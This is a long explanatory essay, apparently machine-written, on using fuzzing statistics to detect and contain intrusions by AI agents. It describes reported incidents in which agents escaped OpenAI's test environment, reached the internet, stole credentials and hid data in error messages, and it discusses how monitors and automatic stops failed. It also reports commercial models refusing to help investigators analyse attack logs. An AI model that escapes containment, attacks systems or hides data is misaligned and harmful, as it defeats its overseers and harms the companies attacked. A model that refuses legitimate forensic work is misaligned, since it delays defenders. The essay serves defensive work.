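OSS-Fuzz, a free service run by Google, continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) wrote that the service generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. By May 2025, according to Google, it covered 1,000 projects and had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. Even at the 2018 rate, one day's inputs outnumber all of those bugs by more than 100 million to one.

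A fuzzer that finds a flaw once will usually find it thousands of times, so OSS-Fuzz has to reduce many crashes to a few causes. It groups crashes that show the same type of error in the same functions. It then minimises an input from the group by removing parts of it, keeping each removal if the program still crashes. The parts that remain are the ones needed to trigger the crash. OSS-Fuzz also checks that the crash happens again, because some crashes depend on timing. It reruns the input on new versions of the program and closes the report when the crash stops.

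*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well language models find bugs, counts a crash only if three runs all crash with the same signature, which consists of the type of error and up to three function names. One flaw can still count as several if the program reaches it by different routes. The benchmark allows this overcounting because finding the true cause of every crash would take manual work.

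### How often grouping goes wrong

The function names in such a signature come from the call stack, the program's list of functions that have started but not finished. Many tools treat two crashes as the same if the last few functions on the list match. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, calls this one of the oldest and most widely used methods. It adds that apparently no one had directly tested the underlying assumption that similar crashes have similar causes.

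*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) uses a small program to illustrate the problem. Either of two functions can call a third, which damages a piece of text and passes it to a fourth. The fourth passes it to a fifth, where the program crashes. Comparing crashes by their last three functions gives the correct count of one flaw. Comparing the last five gives two, because the list then includes whichever of the first two functions started the chain. Comparing only the last two would merge this flaw with any other that damaged the text before the fourth function received it.

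The same study measured these errors on a real program. The researchers collected 57,142 crashing inputs for cxxfilt, a small programming tool, and ran each one on 812 later versions. When an input stopped causing a crash, they checked what the programmers had changed and assigned the input to that fix. Nearly all the inputs triggered one of nine bugs. Grouping them by call stack produced 595 groups, 66 times the number of bugs. Another common method, which compares the parts of the program that each input reaches, treated 57,044 of the inputs as unique.

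Merging different bugs into one group can hide a bug completely, while splitting one bug into many groups wastes time. About 16% of the call-stack groups contained crashes from more than one cause. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both were in groups shared with other bugs, so a tester who examined one input per group could easily have missed it. Three bugs produced 98% of the inputs, while the two rarest produced 12 between them. A random sample of 100 inputs would have about a 2% chance of including any of those 12.

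This was only one program, but *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) found similar splitting across 14 programs with 50 known bugs and more than 300,000 crashing inputs. Its method uses a language model to convert the text of each crash report into a list of numbers, so that reports with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then groups reports that lie close together. The paper compares this method with Crashwalk, a call-stack tool, and with DeFault and Igor, which examine more of what the program did before it crashed. The table shows the total number of groups and two averages across the programs.

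| Method | Groups made from 50 bugs | Inputs that match their group's main bug | Inputs in their bug's largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98% | 69% |
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% |
| DeFault | 28 | 82% | 97% |

A low figure in the third column means a method merged different bugs, and a low figure in the last column means it split single bugs across several groups. GPTrace did much better than the others overall, although Herter and colleagues had to write their own version of DeFault because its code was not public. More than two thirds of Crashwalk's groups came from a single program. GPTrace also did poorly on that program, making 22 groups from eight bugs and still mixing some of the bugs together. On another program it made six groups from six bugs but put about 15% of the inputs in the wrong group, so a correct number of groups doesn't prove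 that the grouping is correct.

*FirmReBugger* (2026), which tests fuzzers on firmware, the software built into devices, shows why both errors are hard to avoid. A slight difference in timing can make a device run one extra function before it crashes, so a single bug looks like two. Two different bugs can also damage the same piece of memory and cause the same crash, so they look like one.

When several groupings are good, GPTrace selects the one with fewer groups. Herter and colleagues reason that a bug hidden by merging will probably turn up again in the next round of fuzzing. An investigator is usually safer with too many groups than too few, because a hidden success may turn up again only when the attacker uses it. It is also safer to examine several attempts from each group, including the most unusual one.

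Hugging Face sorted its attackers' actions into roughly 6,280 clusters, but these results are a reason to treat that number with caution. If the clustering split similar actions as readily as call stacks split crashes, the agents tried far fewer than 6,280 distinct approaches.

### Estimating what an attacker has yet to try

Fuzzing has no natural end, so testers need a way to judge whether more of it would find anything. Böhme compared the problem to a survey of insects in a rainforest. If an ecologist has caught many species only once, there are probably many more to find, but few are left if nearly every catch belongs to a species already caught several times. In fuzzing, each input is like a captured insect, and its species could be the path it takes through the program.

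Suppose that n attempts have produced f₁ kinds of result that appeared exactly once. The chance that the next attempt produces a new kind is then about

f₁ / n

With 10,000 attempts and 120 kinds that appeared once, the chance is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%.

To see why this works, imagine moving any one attempt to the end of the record. Its result would be new there only if no other attempt had produced the same kind, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n attempts. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the formula to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. In the book's simplified simulation, 802 keys appeared exactly once in 2,000 messages, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new key.

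Böhme wrote about software, so applying the formula to an intruder is an inference. A defender could define a kind of attempt by its target, the action and the system's response. A high f₁ / n would suggest that the intruder is still finding new paths, and a low one that it is mostly repeating itself. Even a value of 1.2% is not very reassuring when attempts take little effort, since the next 100 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one new kind.

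Most new kinds of event will be new ways to fail. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, note that the chance of finding a new bug can't exceed the chance of finding anything new. The same limit would apply to an intruder's chance of a new kind of success, as long as events are classified partly by the system's response. Otherwise, a success could look like a repeat of earlier failures.

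The formula also assumes that every attempt is drawn independently from the same unchanging mix. Many fuzzers break this assumption by keeping any input that reaches a new part of the program and trying variations on it, which makes deeper parts easier to reach over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates then fall well below the true risk. A tester who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to continue for orders of magnitude longer.

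An AI agent adapts far more than a fuzzer does, so the formula could badly mislead a defender. Suppose that in the example above, 90 of the 120 kinds seen only once came from the last 1,000 attempts, after the agent stole a credential and reached a new system. The formula still gives 1.2% because the 9,000 older attempts dilute the change, even though 9% of the recent attempts were new. A defender should also track the share of recent attempts that are unlike any earlier attempt, and treat a sudden rise as a possible sign of success. A defender can't use either number to predict what the agent will do after its next discovery.

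The formula can also give an estimate that is too high, because a single input may reach many new parts of a program and each counts as something seen once. Lee and Böhme give an invented example in which the hundredth input enters a large new area and raises the number of parts seen once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one part no other input reached. The example has three such inputs, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error of this method was about a fifth of the formula's.

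The same correction would help with intrusions. An agent that lists a folder of 1,000 private files has made one discovery, but a log might record 1,000 new file names. Counting the attempts that revealed something new, instead of the file names, avoids inflating the total.

Researchers are still looking for a way to tell when adaptation has stopped distorting the estimates. One proposal is to wait until as many kinds have appeared once as have appeared twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this by comparing fuzzers that learn from their results with fuzzers that don't. They warn that the effect of learning could shrink, level off or grow again during a run. The effect seems even less likely to fade steadily in an intrusion, because every captured system gives the attacker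 more to learn.

### Repeated crashes as evidence

A fuzzing tester hopes to find crashes, but in some attacks a crash is the sign of a wrong guess. Operating systems place parts of a program at random positions in memory, so an attacker exploiting a memory flaw often has to guess where something is. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, which then restarts automatically to limit the interruption for users.

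Shacham, Page and colleagues examined this defence in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004). On the 32-bit system they attacked, the relevant part of memory could start in only 65,536 places. The web server replaced each crashed process with a copy that had the same layout, so every wrong guess permanently ruled out one place. Their attack took 216 seconds on average.

Choosing a new layout after each crash only doubles the number of guesses this attack needs on average. An attacker who can rule out places already tried needs about 32,768 guesses, while one who has to start again each time needs 65,536.

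Repeated guessing helps an attacker much more when they can learn the secret in pieces. Newer 64-bit systems have too many possible memory layouts to guess a whole position at once. In *Hacking Blind* (2014), Bittau, Belay and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes test part of a secret value and learn from whether the program crashes. Suppose the secret has eight parts with 256 possible values each. Guessing all of it at once means choosing from about 18 billion billion combinations, while guessing one part at a time takes at most 2,048 attempts (8 × 256). Their automated attack needed fewer than 4,000 requests and about 20 minutes. It relied on the server restarting with the same secret after each crash, since a new secret would make the parts already learned useless.

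A burst of crashes is evidence of a possible attack, and restarting the program unchanged gives the attacker another try. Many companies leave crashes to the staff who keep services running, so the security team may never hear about them. Many bursts are harmless, though. A faulty update can crash a program every time it starts, but these crashes normally happen before any visitor sends a request, and on every machine that received the update. An attack is more likely if the crashes follow requests from outside, happen at the same point in the program and affect only some of the machines that run it.

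Defenders should examine the end of a burst of crashes as closely as its beginning. The crashes may have stopped because the attacker gave up, or because a guess was right. If a monitoring tool closes its alert once the service is stable again, it may do so just after a break-in. Defenders should therefore check the last requests before the crashes stopped and what the program did next.

### Finding the attempts that worked

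Researchers seem to have published little on how to find the first success in a long run of failed intrusion attempts. The approach here is mostly inferred from fuzzing and recorded attacks. The defender first groups failures that had a similar purpose, such as attempts to read private files through one feature of a website, and then searches for successes connected to each group.

An obvious place to look is the first success after related failures. At the US supercomputing centre described earlier, several connections failed the day before the attacker reached a database account that had no password. But ordinary people also fail and then succeed. At the laboratory that Javed and Paxson studied, about 7% of roughly 500 legitimate logins a day failed, so this test alone might flag ten or twenty people a day who had mistyped a password. Most of them would have failed only on their own account,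 so a visitor who fails on several accounts or machines and then succeeds on one deserves much more attention.

An unusually long response can also point to a success, even one that the system recorded as a failure, and size is more reliable than the response code. According to noze, the agents at Hugging Face used a message format that could carry data inside the text of an error message. A log that labelled every error as a failure would then have mislabelled successful transfers.

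Some successes have no related failures because the attacker found or stole a working credential. Defenders can look for these by checking when a credential is first used on a particular system or from a particular network. New employees and new computers cause many such events. They can also cause failed logins, since someone setting up a laptop may mistype a password before logging in from a device the company has never seen. A failed login combined with a first-time use is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than it would be if the two were independent.

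When an attacker learns as it goes, it is also useful to search around its changes of direction. An agent that has tried forty ways to read a file and then begins asking about cloud accounts may have given up on the file, or may have read it and found a cloud credential. The attempts just before the change are worth checking even if they all look like failures.

An investigator can also search for effects instead of attempts. The agents at Hugging Face gained the ability to change the company's source code, but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes and that published software packages matched their expected fingerprints. Network records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. Such checks work even if the record of the attempt is missing. They are also harder for an attacker to defeat with a false report of success or failure.

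The cxxfilt researchers grouped crashing inputs from fuzzing by which repair stopped each crash. After repairing a weakness, a defender could similarly replay the successful attempts against an isolated copy of the repaired system. Any that still work must depend on another weakness. Those that stop working are weaker evidence that they depended on the repaired one, because an attempt may also fail if a credential has expired or the copy differs from the original.

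### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face matched the logs the agents had left on their launchpad with records from its own systems. Sorting about 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so the company had its own language-model agents analyse them. In its July disclosure, it said its agents produced a timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. It said the work took hours instead of the usual days.

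Hugging Face first tried commercial models running on their developers' servers, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and says they treated analyzing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran a compressed version on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

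Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it. This seems sensible, because a refusal during an intrusion delays the response while the attacker may still be active. The refusals are understandable, since models can't easily distinguish investigators from attackers when either might send attack code.

GLM-5.2 also helped decode the data that the agents had scrambled and compressed. Decoding it revealed four times as many stolen credentials as a plain search of the logs. A company that relied on the plain search would have left three quarters of the stolen credentials working, and the attacker could have used any of those to get back in.

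The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis, and the speed claim is the company's own estimate. The model that Wijk and colleagues used for similar work made errors. Investigators can reasonably use a model to pick out likely successes, but they should confirm each important one in records that the attacker could not change.

The reconstruction also has gaps that no model could fill. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it retrieved "some" of the agents' logs and deciphered "most" of their hidden code. The plain search found a quarter of the secrets the company eventually recovered, so its share of all the secrets the agents took is unknown.

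### What outsiders found two months later

In September 2026, Swarm traces decoded 80,000 pieces of attack code that had been public for more than two months. Some contained Hugging Face access keys, which the company had cancelled in July. Hugging Face said it already had copies of the code, but according to Swarm traces, it had not known about this list of links.

Hugging Face may therefore have known nearly everything in the code without knowing where all the copies were. Cancelling a key makes every copy of it useless, but a description of the company's internal network stays useful to anyone who has a copy. Hugging Face asked the researchers to remove such details before they published the data. Until then, anyone who found the links could have read those details.

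Ecologists have a method that helps to judge whether a search is complete. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many in a second catch have marks. Two searches for stolen credentials could work the same way. If one team finds 950, and a second team working independently finds 200, of which 190 are already on the first list, the estimated total is

950 × 200 / 190 = 1,000

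The first team would have found about 95% of them, and about 40 would still be missing from both lists.

If all 80,000 pieces were duplicates, this reasoning suggests that Hugging Face had already recovered nearly all the code of this kind. However, that conclusion relies on the company's own comparison. The two searches were also not fully independent, because both would miss anything the agents deleted or never stored. The researchers' collection, though much larger, is also incomplete because they held back material they had not managed to decode.

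## Stopping an attack in time and testing the defences

Every minute of delay during an attack gives the attacker more attempts, whereas investigators may have months afterwards to work out what happened. Defenders therefore have to decide in advance how quickly to act and on how much evidence. They also need to test their defences against realistic attacks, because untested defences may fail during a real one.

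### Counting delay in attacker actions

The number of actions an attacker can take before staff respond is often more informative than the response time in minutes, which security teams usually measure. The probable AI agent in Amazon's decoy network took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or 7.4 a minute. If staff need half an hour to respond to an alert, an attacker working at that pace takes about 220 more actions.

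The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance of at least one success in the n attempts made during the delay. The table assumes 7.4 attempts a minute. A success rate of 1 in 2,000 might describe an attacker guessing blindly, and 1 in 100 an attacker who has already stolen something useful.

| Time from alert to stop | Attempts | Chance of success at 1 in 2,000 | Chance of success at 1 in 100 |
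|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 4 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 3 minutes | 22 | 1% | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 222 | 11% | 89% |
| 2.5 hours | 1,110 | 43% | over 99% |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | 2,472 | 71% | over 99% |

The two longest delays happened at OpenAI. On 19 July 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual requests involving access rights. According to OpenAI, responders began stopping the agents at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. The alert came 2 hours 40 minutes before the secrets were stolen, early enough to be useful.

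The 2.5-hour delay came on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Instant detection and acknowledgement would have shortened the episode by less than a tenth.

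The attempt counts in the table are only a guide, because OpenAI has not said how fast the agents were working on either day. The actions that Hugging Face recovered averaged 2.7 a minute over the whole campaign, or about 80 every half hour. Many of an attacker's actions are also harmless in themselves.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A mild response can run automatically on weak evidence, while a disruptive one needs stronger evidence. Suppose that a response costs C if the actor turns out to be harmless. If the actor is hostile, responding at once prevents a loss B that would otherwise happen before a person could decide. Acting immediately is worthwhile if the probability that the actor is hostile is greater than

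C / (B + C)

The hours of work below are invented. The last column uses the earlier example of independent signals, in which three signals gave a 5% probability of an attack, four gave 29% and five gave 77%.

| Response | Cost if wrong | Loss prevented if right | Minimum probability | Signals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow replies to one actor | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 3 |
| Demand a fresh login | 0.5 | 20 | 2% | 3 |
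| Revoke one credential | 10 | 100 | 9% | 4 |
| Isolate one machine | 40 | 200 | 17% | 4 |
| Halt a whole service | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 5 |

Slowing replies gives staff more time without blocking anyone. Adding ten seconds to each reply would cut the 222 actions in half an hour to about 99. This works only if all the actor's requests wait in one queue, because otherwise an agent can send several at once. Slowing replies also doesn't prevent the next attempt from succeeding.

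Requiring a fresh login can stop an attacker who has taken over an employee's open session. It is less useful against stolen credentials that belong to programs, as many of those taken from Hugging Face did, because nobody is there to answer the prompt. Defenders can give programs credentials that expire quickly and work only from a particular machine.

Revoking a credential does not stop an attacker who can make new ones. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the company's package server used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the stolen key material in the server's cache and used it to regain administrator access. Cancelling individual tokens would not have kept the agents out while the signing key still worked.

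Isolating a machine works only if the attacker has not already spread to others. At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 workers, so isolating the first one late would have left them 40 others. Delay also means more to clean up. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

### When automatic responses go wrong

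In the earlier example, grouping records by actor produced about ten false alerts and one real one a day. If the company revoked a credential after every alert, the ten mistakes would waste 100 hours of work and the correct action would save 100, for no net gain. That example assumed an attack every day. With one attack a month, the company would lose about 3,000 hours for every 100 it saved. It would need far fewer false alerts before automating this response.

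Attackers can also trigger responses on purpose. Suppose a company locks an account for half an hour after five failed logins. An attacker who knew only the usernames could keep 44 accounts locked indefinitely by making 7.4 attempts a minute, and those could include the accounts of everyone on the security team.

Severe responses should therefore depend on evidence that is hard to create in someone else's name. Anyone can trigger a failed login on another person's account, but only someone who controls the account can use a decoy password from inside it. Requiring such evidence reduces the problem, though an attacker with several stolen accounts might still sacrifice one to cause disruption.

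A company can also limit how many accounts or machines its software may cut off in an hour before a person has to approve more. An attacker could deliberately reach that limit and then carry on, so reaching it should page someone. A few closely monitored emergency accounts should be exempt from automatic lockout, or responders may be unable to get in.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI changed

Hugging Face fixed the two flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents run code. It also rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. The change most relevant to delay is that its alerting now pages a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week.

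In July, an alert when the agents first read private files, followed by a page ten minutes later, would have left responders more than 11 hours to revoke the leaked credentials before any agent ran its own commands on a worker. But a page is useful only if the person who receives it has the authority to act.

OpenAI's August report set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after monitoring of agents' reasoning finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff instead let a suspicious test run continue.

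In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop its job. At 7.4 actions a minute, an attacker could take about four more actions in that time. But if the August limits still apply and staff use all the time they allow, an hour passes before the decision. The attacker would then take about 450 actions in total, and the 35 seconds would account for only 1% of the delay.

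Removing the human decision saves much more time. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. An automatic stop failed in September, so this one needs regular testing. If Control Room itself goes down, it also stops model output. This is the safer way to fail, but it interrupts research whenever the system breaks.

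The company under attack has no such switch. Hugging Face could not stop models running at OpenAI and could only cut off their access to its own systems.

### Removing paths or reacting faster

Marcus Hutchins, who argues that basic defences still work against AI agents, thinks companies put too much effort into fast detection. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, he cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The fastest took 27 seconds. A company has to get from the first alert to full containment before the attacker makes that move. If containment takes 30 minutes, an average human attacker will move before it is complete, even if software reviews the alerts instantly.

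Hutchins adds that getting other departments to agree on a response can take days, often longer than reviewing the alerts. Companies also leave stolen credentials active to avoid interrupting their legitimate users. He would rather remove attackers' opportunities in advance, such as administrator passwords that work on every machine.

His argument is strongest when detection comes late. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts before the first alert and 222 after it, with a success rate of 1 in 2,000. The chance of a break-in is 46%. An instant response would reduce it only to 39%, because the first 1,000 attempts would already have happened. If the company instead closed enough paths to cut the success rate to 1 in 20,000, the chance would fall to 6%, even without a faster response. But if the alert came after only 20 attempts, either measure alone would reduce the chance to about 1%.

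The July intrusion supports his point about excess permissions. One shared account with too many permissions gave the agents access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, while narrower access rules blocked some of their requests elsewhere. At OpenAI on 19 July, the agents took over the underlying machine through a publicly known flaw in its operating system, which an update might have fixed.

The case also supports his view that alerts are rarely the bottleneck. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. Faster detection would not have helped with the alerts staff had already seen and dismissed.

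The support for closing known flaws is weaker, because the agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment through unreported flaws and began the attack on Hugging Face with credentials that users had exposed. OpenAI concludes that narrow permissions and isolation matter as much as ever, but that a defender should never rely on a single control.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview fully took over an undefended simulated network in only 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins also finds this reassuring, but it is less so when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. Hutchins estimates that each attempt costs $2,500 to $12,500, which might deter some criminals but probably not a government.

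Removing excess permissions is probably the best place for most companies to start, because it limits what an attacker gains from any flaw, including an unknown one. The work is slow, though, and detection has to cover the attack paths that remain.

### Testing with recorded and live agents

A company can test its detectors by replaying a recorded attack in a copy of its network. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) published suitable logs from cochise, an agent they built to attack corporate networks. Cochise starts inside a deliberately vulnerable network of five Windows machines and tries to take over user accounts. They ran each of five combinations of language models six times, for up to two hours per run. The logs contain every command, its result and the time.

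Even runs with the same models differed a lot. In the six that used OpenAI's o1 to plan and GPT-4o to carry out the plans, the number of commands per run, estimated from logged averages, ranged from about 105 to 330. A detector tuned on the busiest run might miss the quietest. The average pace was 1.8 commands a minute, about a quarter of the pace of the visitor to Amazon's decoy. The logs are a convenient starting point, but they are a poor guide to what current agents can do because both models date from 2024.

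The logs also contain only the attacker's side, so the defender has to rerun the commands in the copy to produce the records a detector would read. Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding the network after every run because the agent's actions can damage it.

Replaying a log cannot test containment properly, because a recorded attack does not adapt to the defender's response. If the defender revokes a credential, the recorded commands keep using it, whereas a live agent would look for another. The company therefore needs live agents to test whether its responses work, as well as replays to compare detectors on identical attacks.

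Both kinds of test should vary the conditions that detectors depend on. For example, a defender could run the attack at a quarter of its original speed, at the original speed and at four times that speed, and at each speed divide it among 1, 25 or 700 identities. Each of these nine versions should run once with no harmless automation in the background, once with the normal amount and once with twice the normal amount, which makes 27 combinations. The automation should include programs that fail often, such as coding agents and scripts with expired passwords.

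Each combination needs many runs. A detector that misses one attack in ten still has a 53% chance of catching all of six attacks, but only a 4% chance of catching all of 30. The thousands of actions within a run don't make up for too few runs, because those actions all follow from the same early choices. Running each combination 30 times, at two hours per run, would take 1,620 hours, or about a week on ten copies of the network.

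Most published tests of attacking agents use targets that never respond. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) adds a defender, a language model that tries to identify each attack using only the Windows machine's activity records. At the weakest setting, the defender has no detection rules and the records include ordinary background activity. The middle setting adds four rules and removes the background activity. At the strongest, the defender also has information about the attacker's known methods. The attacker succeeded in 79% of runs overall, and less often against stronger defenders.

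This is a better test than an inert target, but parts of the design favour each side. The attacker and defender take turns, so the defender can check for an attack after every action, while a real team might respond 222 actions later. The attacker is told why it was caught, which a real intruder would rarely find out. The two stronger settings also remove the background activity, so it is impossible to tell how much the rules helped or how many false alerts they would raise in ordinary use.

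Companies have begun to test themselves in similar ways. OpenAI is adding automated probes of its controls and decoys inside its research systems, and is working towards having its own agents attack those systems continuously. The security company Mitiga modelled how its own platform would fare against the July intrusion and graded the result in *Hugging Face Agentic Attack*. Other companies could usefully copy the exercise, though a vendor's grade for its own product is weak evidence that the product works.

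### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a defender needs to know.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker actions before the first alert | The median over all runs | Leaving out runs that raised no alert |
| Alerts before the first success | The share of all runs in which the alert came first | Deciding what counts as a success after seeing the results |
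| False alerts per day | Alerts about harmless activity on the real network | Counting them on a test network with no real users |
| Successes later found | Successes that investigators found, divided by all successes | Believing the agent's own claims of success |

Suppose that 24 of 30 runs raise an alert, after 40 actions on average. If nine of those alerts came after the attacker's first success, only half of the runs produced a warning before it. Even an alert that comes before the first success can be too late. For example, if the first success comes 100 actions after the alert and the attacker can take 222 actions before the company responds, the company can't prevent that success. The defender should therefore also report how many runs left enough time for the actual response.

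A short trial provides little evidence about how often a detector raises false alerts. If the detector raises none in a week and false alerts occur independently, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three a week.

The share of successes that investigators find is easier to measure in a test than after a real attack, because the tester can check every machine and list every success. The investigators should work only from the records they would have in a real case, without the agent's log or the tester's list.

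### Faults in public test data

Many researchers test detectors on public datasets because test networks take time to build and companies rarely share their records. Several of the best-known datasets have serious faults. Mahoney and Chan found in 2003 that in the traffic DARPA commissioned in 1999, a counter carried by every packet took certain values only during attacks, so a detector could score well by learning this quirk of the simulation. Tavallaee and colleagues reported in 2009 that about three quarters of the records in KDD Cup 99, a dataset derived from DARPA's earlier traffic, were duplicates.

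Newer data have problems too. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined CICIDS2017, a widely used set of simulated attacks, and had to correct or relabel more than 20% of its traffic. Some records labelled as attacks contained nothing harmful, and a corrected version of the dataset marks such records as "attempted". This matters a great deal for exploratory attacks, because a detector trained on the original labels could not learn to distinguish failed attacks from successful ones.

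Good data can also give misleading results if researchers use them badly. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. The most common, present at least partly in 90% of papers, was using data that did not represent real conditions. In 73%, the detector had some access during training to information it would not have in practice. Other errors included ignoring how rare attacks are and testing only in a laboratory. Arp and colleagues also re-examined a neural-network detector and found that a simple statistical rule did better on traffic from hijacked home devices.

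Later checks suggest that the field has not solved these problems. Bilot's and Guerra's teams found similar problems in detectors based on provenance graphs, where simple methods matched or beat complicated ones. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 security papers for nine errors specific to language models and found at least one in every paper. One concern is that a model may have seen the test data during training, which is a risk with public attack logs such as cochise's.

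A company testing its own defences can avoid some of these errors by setting aside agent runs that nobody looks at until the detector is final. At least some of these runs should come from a newer model than the one used for tuning, because the next attacker will probably use one. The company should also test a simple count of failures per actor on the same runs, and keep the more complicated detector only if it does clearly better.
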